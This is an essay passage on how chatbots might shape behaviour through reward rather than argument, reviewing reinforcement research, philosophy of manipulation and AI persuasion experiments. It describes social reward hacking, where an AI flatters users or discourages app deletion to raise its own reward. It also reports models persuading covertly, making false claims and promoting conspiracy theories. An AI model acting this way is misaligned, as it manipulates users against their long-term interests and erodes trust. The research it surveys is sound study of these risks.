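# How conversational AI could influence people through reward rather than argument

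## How reward changes behaviour without changing beliefs

A chatbot can influence what people do through belief, as an adviser or a newspaper does, by offering facts, reasons or testimony that change what they think is true or good. It can also influence them through motivation. People tend to repeat what they find rewarding, so a chatbot that is flattering, funny or surprising can draw someone into doing something without a matching change in what they believe.

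Suppose a student uses a chatbot to prepare for a Spanish exam. One evening it tells her that short daily sessions help her remember vocabulary better than one long session, and suggests that she come back tomorrow. This is a reason to return that she can check with a teacher or a textbook. Most of the chatbot's replies are ordinary, but occasionally one makes her laugh or points out something about her that her friends have missed. Within two weeks she is opening the app on the bus and in bed, though nobody has argued that she should. Both the advice and the occasional delightful reply bring her back, and nobody could separate their effects by looking at a log of her visits.

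### Why reward needs no agreement

The student can resist the advice because it makes a claim she can reject. People who hear a claim ask, more or less consciously, who is making it, what that person stands to gain and whether it fits with what they already know. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. If the student suspects that the company simply wants her back, she can stop believing the advice, and then it gives her no reason to return. Plenty of bad arguments still get past these checks.

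Reinforcement is defined as a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, regardless of what the person thinks of that consequence. A delightful reply from a conversational AI can therefore lead a student to come back more often without claiming that she should, which leaves her no claim to reject. To resist, she would have to notice the pattern in her own behaviour and act against it.

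Drug research offers striking evidence that reward can change behaviour without any matching belief. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, the first button gave saline and the second gave a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no pleasure, no arousal and no detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they called placebo, although they would not work for a real placebo.

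These experiments show that behaviour can follow a reward that people believe is absent, but they leave open whether praise from a chatbot is ever strong enough to have a comparable effect. Cocaine and morphine act on the brain directly, whereas a person has to read and understand a friendly sentence before it can please them.

Reinforcement may also need awareness, even though it doesn't need agreement. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) flashed symbols between visual masks, so briefly that participants mostly could not see them. Pressing a key won a token after one symbol and lost a token after the other. When participants had consciously seen the symbol, their hearts slowed more after a loss than after a win, which is the usual bodily sign of registering an error. When they had not seen it, there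 was no such difference. An earlier experiment with masked cues, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, found that people could learn from rewards without perceiving the cues, so the matter is in dispute. The dispute matters less for the student than it might seem, because she sees every reply, but she can easily overlook the connection between those replies and how often she reaches for her phone.

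### A rule for learning from reward

Psychologists and computer scientists describe this kind of learning with a short formula:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the learner currently expects, r is the reward it receives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. After each try, the learner moves V a fraction α of the way towards r.

If a reward of 1 arrives every time, α is 0.1 and V starts at 0, the first error is 1 and V rises to 0.1. The second error is 0.9, and V rises to 0.19. After 22 tries V has passed 0.9. As V approaches 1, the error approaches zero, so V almost stops changing even though the reward is the same size.

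If the same reward of 1 instead arrives at random, a quarter of the time, V settles around 0.25. Each rewarded reply then produces an error of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each unrewarded reply an error of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The errors average out to zero over the long run (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25), but they never stop. However long the student uses the chatbot, a brilliant reply is still better than she expected.

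This pattern has a counterpart in the brain. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, summarises three decades of recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. The neurons fire above their resting rate when a reward exceeds expectation, stay at that rate when the animal fully expected the reward, and drop below it when an expected reward does not arrive. This matches r − V closely enough that many researchers treat dopamine as the brain's teaching signal. That interpretation is not settled, because different dopamine neurons behave differently, some of the signal may regulate how vigorously the animal moves, and, on a rival account, dopamine conveys which events cause which others.

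Cesarano's paper, which proposes a hypothesis about teaching methods for autistic learners, adds the person's present need and the delay before reward to the rule. The paper sets r equal to the value of the outcome multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for the learner's current motivation, so the same kind sentence is a larger reward for someone who badly lacks kindness. Credit for an action shrinks by a constant factor with each step between the action and the first sign of reward. If that factor is 0.8, about a third of the credit remains after five steps. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, so in theory it could reinforce behaviour strongly, though Cesarano cautions against applying a fixed time limit from single synapses to human learning.

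### Unpredictable rewards and extinction

A variable-ratio schedule rewards a behaviour after an unpredictable number of repetitions. If the average is four, the reward might follow the second try, then the seventh after that, then the very next one. Slot machines are the standard example. A person on such a schedule can't find out whether the next try will be rewarded without making it.

Extinction is the decline of a behaviour after its reward stops. In experiments, behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually outlasts behaviour that was rewarded every time, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. The formula above predicts the opposite, that weakly rewarded behaviour disappears first. With no further reward, V takes 22 tries to fall below 0.1 if it starts at 1, but only nine if it starts at 0.25. The simple rule therefore can't explain the effect on its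 own.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* offers one explanation for why behaviour lasts longer without reward if it was only sometimes rewarded before: persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. Ten unrewarded tries mean ten missing rewards for an animal used to a reward every time, but an animal used to one in four needs forty unrewarded tries to miss as many. A related explanation, in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, is that partial reward makes extinction, when rewards stop, hard to tell apart from training. Someone rewarded one time in four will, by chance, get no reward in about one of every eighteen sets of ten tries, so a run of ten misses is poor evidence that anything has changed. A third possibility, from research on birds in *Avian Emotions*, is that partly rewarded animals have learned to respond just after a disappointment,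 while animals rewarded every time have had no practice at it.

The effect has appeared in many species, but it does not always occur. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, trained mice to expect sugar pellets after a sound or a light. Some cues led to sugar every time and others half the time. The experimenters made the cues that led to sugar half the time shorter, so that the mice received the same amount of sugar per second of either kind of cue. Responding to the two kinds of cue faded at the same speed. This conflicts with an earlier study that also equalised the rates but found slower fading after partial reward.

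There is less evidence from humans. According to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals. Programmes that teach parents to manage difficult behaviour rely on rewarding good behaviour, but *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports that researchers have hardly studied some of the principles behind these programmes in basic learning experiments with children. Evidence is sparse even for gambling, where the idea is most familiar, according to earlier work cited in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*.

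The rewards that chatbot users describe are closer to a reward on every try than to a slot machine's unpredictable payouts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. Its central finding is a pattern it calls the AI Genie, in which users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. People hooked on companion characters described endless compliments and someone who was there around the clock. Some people did name varied replies as the attraction, and one said the unmatched variety had damaged their attention span more than social media ever had.

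A reliable reward can keep a behaviour going at a high rate simply because V is high, even without surprise, but the behaviour should fade fairly quickly if the reward stops. If the reward is erratic, people should keep trying long after the replies have become dull. We can't tell from Reddit reports which case is more common, because the reports come from people who chose to write about a problem, and they contain no measurement of how rewarding each reply was.

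### Wanting, liking and habit

A change in the student's beliefs could still explain why she returns to the chatbot. She has learned that it is often entertaining, and she goes back because she enjoys being entertained. On this view, V is just her belief about how good the next conversation will be, and returning is as reasonable as going back to a good restaurant. This description will often be right, but two bodies of research suggest how it can fail.

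Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. In the 1980s most of them thought that dopamine produced the pleasure. Berridge and his collaborators tested this by watching the faces of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

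In 1993, Robinson and Berridge published a theory of addiction based on this. They proposed that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and anything associated with it, so wanting grows for years while liking stays the same or declines. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. They also point to people with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food.

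Unpredictability appears to increase wanting in particular. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food, even though the first cue predicts food less reliably.

The theory was originally about drugs, and the researchers who developed it extended it to gambling, food and sex only as brain-imaging evidence came in. None of their findings concern chatbots. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that the two processes usually occur together in ordinary life, with addiction the most prominent exception. Researchers have to measure whether they also diverge in conversation with an AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured this in a month-long trial of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user.

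The other body of research concerns habit. An action is goal-directed when a person performs it because they expect a certain outcome and currently want it. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers because of past repetition, whether or not the person still wants the outcome. Experimenters distinguish the two with a devaluation test. They train an animal to press a lever for a particular food, then reduce the food's value, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. Then they offer the lever again without delivering any food. An animal that was pressing to get the food should press less at once, while one that was pressing from habit should carry on until it has received the unwanted food again and learned from that. According to Cesarano, goal-directed control tends to dominate early in training and habit after long practice.

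The day after the exam is a rough devaluation test for the student, because she no longer needs Spanish vocabulary. If she was using the app only to learn vocabulary, she should stop opening it. If she still opens it whenever she sits down on the bus, either the bus has become a trigger or she was using the app for something other than Spanish.

Robinson and Berridge are unconvinced that habit explains much of addiction. They argue that the devaluation test defines a habit by its lack of sensitivity to the goal, and that an intense urge would also persist after the goal lost its value. They add that in animal studies, such persistent drug-seeking usually appears only under special training schedules. People with addictions are also very ingenious at finding money and dealers, which is hard to explain as an automatic routine. The objection seems right to the extent that persistence after devaluation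 rules out one explanation of a behaviour but leaves several others possible.

### When influence of this kind is manipulation

Reward is not sinister in itself. Teachers praise students, employers pay staff and friends are good company. Philosophers who write about manipulation have tried to say what separates such influence from the objectionable kind. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most of their answers under three ideas.

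The first idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Conditioning is a stock example because it supposedly produces behaviour without deliberation, although according to the encyclopedia, popular and philosophical writers have wildly exaggerated how well such techniques work. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a popular version of the idea, which equates manipulation with hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This would cover a student who has no idea why she keeps opening the app. But it would leave out nagging and guilt trips, which are impossible to miss and which people ordinarily count as manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing well for a job interview.

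A second group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which can be a false belief, misplaced guilt or attention to the wrong thing. Praise that leads the student to overrate her Spanish would count, and it would work through both belief and motivation because it misleads and pleases her. Honest charm and peer pressure would not count, which is a difficulty for these accounts because many people regard both as manipulative.

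Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the case of a patient who remains unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient's beliefs about the drug have not changed, so this account is the closest to influence through motivation. A chatbot that acts hurt when the student says goodbye would be applying the same kind of pressure. But most philosophers who describe such cases treat pressure as only one form of manipulation and allow that trickery may be another. Robert Noggle has tried to unite the two by arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, since trickery leads people to adopt a faulty attitude and pressure leads them to act against their better judgement.

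Chatbots are a problem for any account of manipulation that requires a manipulator with intentions. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could easily arrive at tactics that nobody chose but that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers reply that manipulation does not require intention. Michael Klenk argues that what matters is carelessness, which he describes as influencing people by some method while disregarding whether it gives them good reasons.

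Engineers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical score, called a reward, and the system learns to produce whatever raises it. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) use the name "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that raises its own short-term reward but harms the user's long-term well-being. The short-term reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosure or higher ratings.

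The student's enjoyment and the model's training reward can reinforce each other. She enjoys a compliment and gives the reply a high rating. If the company trains on ratings, the next version of the model gives more compliments, and she has more to enjoy. No one needs to have decided that she should spend her evenings this way. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the problem may be most worrying when no one intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a scammer. Their paper is conceptual. It gathers examples, such as excessive flattery and companion characters that dissuade users from deleting the app, but does not estimate how often social reward hacking happens or how much harm it does.

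### Four tests

Influence through belief and influence through motivation can produce the same behaviour, so counting visits or messages is not enough to tell them apart. Four questions help, but each can miss relevant evidence.

One test is whether behaviour changes without a matching change of belief. The clearest case is the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless. With a chatbot, researchers would measure both what people think and what they do, and look for changes in behaviour without changes in belief. However, they can only find the beliefs they ask about. Someone whose opinion of the product has not changed may still have come to believe, accurately, that it will cheer them up. The test also misses rewards that change beliefs in the process, as flattery does.

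One way to tell whether an influence works through reward or belief is to check whether it survives disclosure or correction. Telling people that a claim was false, or that its source had a motive, should weaken an influence that depends on their believing the claim, but not necessarily one that works through reward. Shen and colleagues report one user of a companion chatbot who knew it was not real but was too used to it to stop. Survival is only weak evidence of reward, however, because false beliefs also often linger after a correction. An effect that disappears may still have worked through reward, because warmth can stop being pleasant once people learn that a company engineered it. With nagging and guilt trips, there may be nothing to disclose, because users can already see them.

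*Do people continue while liking or endorsing it less?* If people enjoy something less but use it as much or more, this suggests that wanting has separated from liking, or that they are acting against their own judgement. The test misses people who still enjoy it, such as those in the ten-year study of drinkers who developed a disorder, whose liking never fell. Measuring wanting separately helps to identify such cases. The test can also give false positives, because people persist with many things they do not enjoy, such as exercise and tax returns, for reasons they fully endorse.

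*Does the behaviour persist once its outcome loses value?* If the student keeps opening the app after her exam, the exam no longer explains her behaviour. This test misses the early effects of reward, when reward has drawn people in but they still want the outcome and would stop if they didn't. Persistence is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a habit, a strong urge, or another outcome that the researchers never devalued. A chatbot offers many outcomes at once, so the student may have finished with Spanish but still want the jokes.

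## What argument does: AI persuasion experiments on attitudes and actions

Experiments with conversational AI show that giving people reasons can change their attitudes, although research on election campaigns seems to suggest that it hardly ever does. If it hardly ever did, most of a chatbot's influence would have to come from something other than argument, and reward would be an obvious candidate. The evidence on actions is more complicated. One large study suggests that what changes people's opinions differs from what gets them to act.

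Evidence from election campaigns gives little support to the idea that argument changes votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) covers 40 earlier field experiments in the United States and nine new ones. In both sets, contact from a campaign had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. Persuasion appeared in only two situations. One was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns reached people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect later decayed.

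According to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the average 2020 advertisement for candidates below the presidential level moved vote choice by about 1.5 points when people watched it in a survey, but the estimated effect in the field was about a hundred times smaller.

All of this concerns short messages that are the same for everyone, on a question where most voters already know which party they prefer. It doesn't show what would happen if someone spent ten minutes with a voter and answered each of their objections.

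### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a good test of argument because psychologists often explain belief in them by the needs it meets, such as feeling in control or special. If that is right, evidence should do little to change the belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence with some of them for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The others talked to the same model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

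In the first of two experiments, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more on a 0-to-100 scale among people who had argued with the model than in the control group. Just over a quarter of the people who had argued with the model no longer leaned towards the theory. The effect had not faded two months later. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

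Members of the control group also had an attentive conversation partner, and their beliefs hardly changed. In the few cases where the theory was true, such as the MK Ultra programme, arguing with the model did not significantly reduce belief either. Both results suggest that the content of the argument accounted for much of the drop in belief. However, each conversation mixed facts with social cues, and the researchers did not vary the two separately. They also measured intentions rather than actions. Participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, but not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, which few had wanted to do anyway.

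AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by only 4.6 points but still fell by about 11.

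People found the chatbot that supported the theory more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. Yet the two chatbots' average effects did not differ significantly, and very large changes of mind, of 40 points or more, were more common among people who heard the case against the theory (16%) than among those who heard the case for it (7%). If agreeableness accounted for much of the persuasion, the chatbot that supported the theory should have had a clear advantage.

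Belief in the theory dropped below its starting level after a second conversation, in which the chatbot admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims. We would expect this if the false claims had worked because people believed them, although the correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI.

### More facts, less accuracy

Much larger experiments on political opinions point to the same mechanism. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation.

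The researchers gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. Models given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more and the best result of any strategy. Two approaches that depend more on the listener did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and draws out personal experiences.

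The researchers also counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used the one with the highest score. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, and conversations contained about one more claim on average. Selecting replies for return visits or high ratings instead might have quite different effects.

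The extra persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate by the researchers' standard. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only 62% accurate when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to fabricate information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Accuracy may have dropped because GPT-4o was making more than 25 claims per conversation and ran out of true ones that supported its side.

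The evidence is less clear on whether people need a conversation to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a single generic one.

A month after people had talked to GPT-4o about politics, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, a much faster decline than in the conspiracy experiments. Perhaps people keep hearing about taxes and immigration from other sources, whereas few hear another detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory they believe.

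### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, most of whom had good reason to do well. These included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

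| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed and length seem to explain most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

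This comparison doesn't completely separate information from reward. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, almost 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 to 7 points. The better evidence for the role of information is that the number of claims closely predicted persuasion among the human persuaders as well as among the AI conditions.

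Persuading people with many claims differs somewhat from reasoning with them. The participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The researchers could not determine why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. All three explanations involve changing what people believe, but the last involves hardly any weighing of reasons.

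Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Signing petitions

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, so a change in attitude may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign,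 people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than the control group. They also donated 8p more of their bonus payment to the organisation, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could move the money to another charity. They made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for the organisation with each click, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

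The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Signing rose by 19.7 points, and people were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation. The researchers compared eight strategies:

- Emotional activation, which uses vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
- Implementation intentions, in which the person plans when, where and how they will act.
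- Identity labelling, which describes the person as someone who turns their values into action.
- Commitment escalation, which leads from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge.
- Anticipated regret, in which the person imagines how they would feel if they did nothing.
- Information about the issue, with facts and expert findings about why it is important.
- Information about impact, with evidence of what an individual's action achieves.
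- A combined strategy, in which the model can use any of the others as it sees fit.

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue shifted attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared effects on attitudes with effects on signing across all the conditions. If changing opinions is how AI gets people to act, the conditions that changed opinions most should also have increased signing most. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation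 was statistically significant. How much people said they had learned from the conversation strongly predicted the change in attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

AI also changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what someone favours, from mobilisation, which gets someone to act on what they already favour. Argument seems to be good at persuading people, but mobilising them may take something else. The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the campaign experiments with an average effect of zero, because they measured which candidate people chose, not whether they voted.

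### How much the missing correlation can show

The petition study provides good evidence that a conversation with an AI can get people to act without making them think much better of the cause. The evidence that beliefs have little to do with why people signed is much weaker.

The correlations were calculated across conditions, and there were only 15 conditions for one and eight for the other. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value between about −0.47 and 0.55. For 0.18 across eight conditions, the range is about −0.60 to 0.79. So the data can't exclude a fairly strong relationship between changing attitudes and getting signatures. But the researchers found very strong correlations between learning and attitudes with the same number of conditions, so they would probably have noticed an equally strong relationship between attitudes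 and signatures.

There was also little variation in signing to explain, with only 7.5 points between the best and worst strategies. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could shift each estimate by up to about three points in either direction, and such random error tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The effects on attitudes varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Even if the true correlation were zero, belief could still have contributed to signing. Giving information about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting signatures, but it still had about two-thirds of the effect of the best strategy, so what the eight strategies had in common may have mattered more than their differences. In all of them, people spent several minutes discussing a petition that the control group had not discussed, with a partner who was steering them towards signing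 it. Some people may have signed because the conversation reminded them of a cause they cared about, or because refusing would have felt awkward.

Others may have changed beliefs that the researchers did not count as attitudes. The attitude questions measured how much people supported the petition and the organisation. Someone who already strongly supported a ban on some farming practice could sign a petition because she learned that it was likely to influence the government. This new belief would lead her to sign without changing her support for the cause.

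A later donation experiment suggests this possibility is worth taking seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI to use facts about what individual donations achieve, one of the eight strategies in the petition study. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

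Facts about a cause might therefore change opinions, while facts about what one person can do for it might help people to act. But the AI used only one strategy in this experiment, so we can't tell whether those facts made the difference. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated.

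Another limitation of the petition study is that it paid participants about £12 an hour, so the AI did not have to attract or hold their attention. Outside a survey, few people would choose to spend seven minutes discussing electoral reform with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage at all may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of technique does. If so, reward could be important even where argument does all the persuading, because a chatbot that people already enjoy talking to would have an audience for its arguments, whereas a political campaign has to pay for one.

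None of these experiments tests reinforcement. That would require an action that people can repeat, a reward that follows it for some people but not others, and a count of how often each group repeats it. In the petition study, people had one chance to sign, and the AI's efforts came before it. Several of the strategies did appeal to feelings. Anticipated regret and outrage put pressure on people, and it is pleasant to hear that you act on your values. A model leading someone towards a pledge may also have praised each small commitment, which could have encouraged the next one. But the researchers did not vary how much praise people received, so the study can't show whether praise affected who signed.

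## What direct rewards do: drug treatment and interview experiments

Addiction clinics have tested reinforcement directly for more than thirty years. Patients give urine samples several times a week. Some receive a voucher or a chance to win a prize each time a sample tests negative for the drug, while others receive only the usual care. Researchers then count the negative samples in each group. Clinicians call the treatment contingency management because the reward is contingent on the test result.

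In the early 1990s, Stephen Higgins and his colleagues designed a voucher schedule for people addicted to cocaine. The first clean sample earned $2.50, and each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the last. Every third clean sample in a row also earned a $10 bonus. A patient who gave three samples a week for 12 weeks, all clean, collected $997.50 in vouchers to exchange for goods. Relapse was expensive because a positive or missed test earned nothing and reset the voucher to $2.50. Someone who had been clean for seven weeks would otherwise have received $28.75 for the next sample.

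Other clinics use prize draws, which cost less. In the version Nancy Petry introduced, patients who give a clean sample draw slips from a bowl of 500. Half the slips carry only the words "good job". Most of the others win something worth about $1, some win about $20, and one wins about $100. The draw is close to a variable-ratio schedule, since patients can't know which clean sample will bring a large prize.

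*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a 2021 meta-analysis, combined trials of people taking a medicine such as methadone. Of 22 studies of abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine, 18 found a statistically significant benefit. The average difference from the control groups was 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). With an effect of this size, about 76% of patients offered rewards do better than the average control patient, compared with 50% if rewards had no effect. For abstinence from illicit opioids, the effect was 0.58 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 72%. No other treatment has reliably increased abstinence from stimulants in randomised trials.

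The results for opioids are less consistent than that figure suggests. Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues (2017), in *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, found that rewards reduced the use of cocaine and tobacco, but found no evidence of an effect on the use of non-prescribed opiates alone. According to earlier meta-analyses summarised in *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, rewards increased opioid abstinence more when patients received them immediately, and affected clinic attendance less than abstinence. But in one trial described in *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder*, a reward of $10 per session almost doubled the number of sessions that people with cocaine problems attended.

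The vouchers can work without changing what patients think about cocaine, and the treatment may suit people who have little motivation to change. But urine tests measure only whether patients used the drug, so they can't rule out that months of abstinence also changed some patients' views of it.

Contingency management is also done openly. The clinic explains the terms in advance, patients consent to them, and anyone can work out what a relapse would cost. A patient who stays clean for a $28.75 voucher can say that this is the reason. The trials are therefore strong evidence that rewards change behaviour when people know about them and have agreed to them, but much weaker evidence about rewards that people haven't noticed.

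### After the payments stop

If the vouchers alone produced abstinence, it should decline by extinction once they end. Ainscough and colleagues found too little evidence to judge the long-term effects, but a study of an extended programme gives some reason to expect a decline. Researchers compared 12 weeks of payments with 36 weeks among people taking methadone who also had a cocaine problem. Patients on the longer programme gave more cocaine-free samples in weeks 24 to 36, when only they could still earn payments. This suggests that some patients' abstinence depended on continued payment.

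Other results are more encouraging. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a Canadian trial from 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which people who had received contingency management were more likely to be abstinent a year later than people given other treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy. In another trial, patients who could earn money for 12 weeks by staying off cocaine did better over an 18-month follow-up than those who couldn't, and patients who also had therapy did best. That result is an average over the whole follow-up, so it doesn't show how much of the difference remained at the end.

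The effect of the vouchers could last because other rewards replace them, without the vouchers having trained a permanent response. Someone who has been off cocaine for three months may have a job again, or relatives who have started answering their calls, and these rewards continue after the clinic stops paying.

### Rewarding opinions with approval

A chatbot can offer attention and agreement, though it usually has no vouchers to give. In the 1950s, psychologists tested whether attention and agreement could reinforce what people say.

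In the best-known attempt, Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), 17 students held what seemed to be ordinary conversations with 24 people, mainly friends and roommates. The conversations took place mostly in student bedrooms, on subjects from Marxism to Liberace. For the first ten minutes, the student only counted how many of the other person's statements began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". For the next ten, the student agreed with or paraphrased every opinion stated this way. For the last ten, the student either disagreed with each opinion or did not respond.

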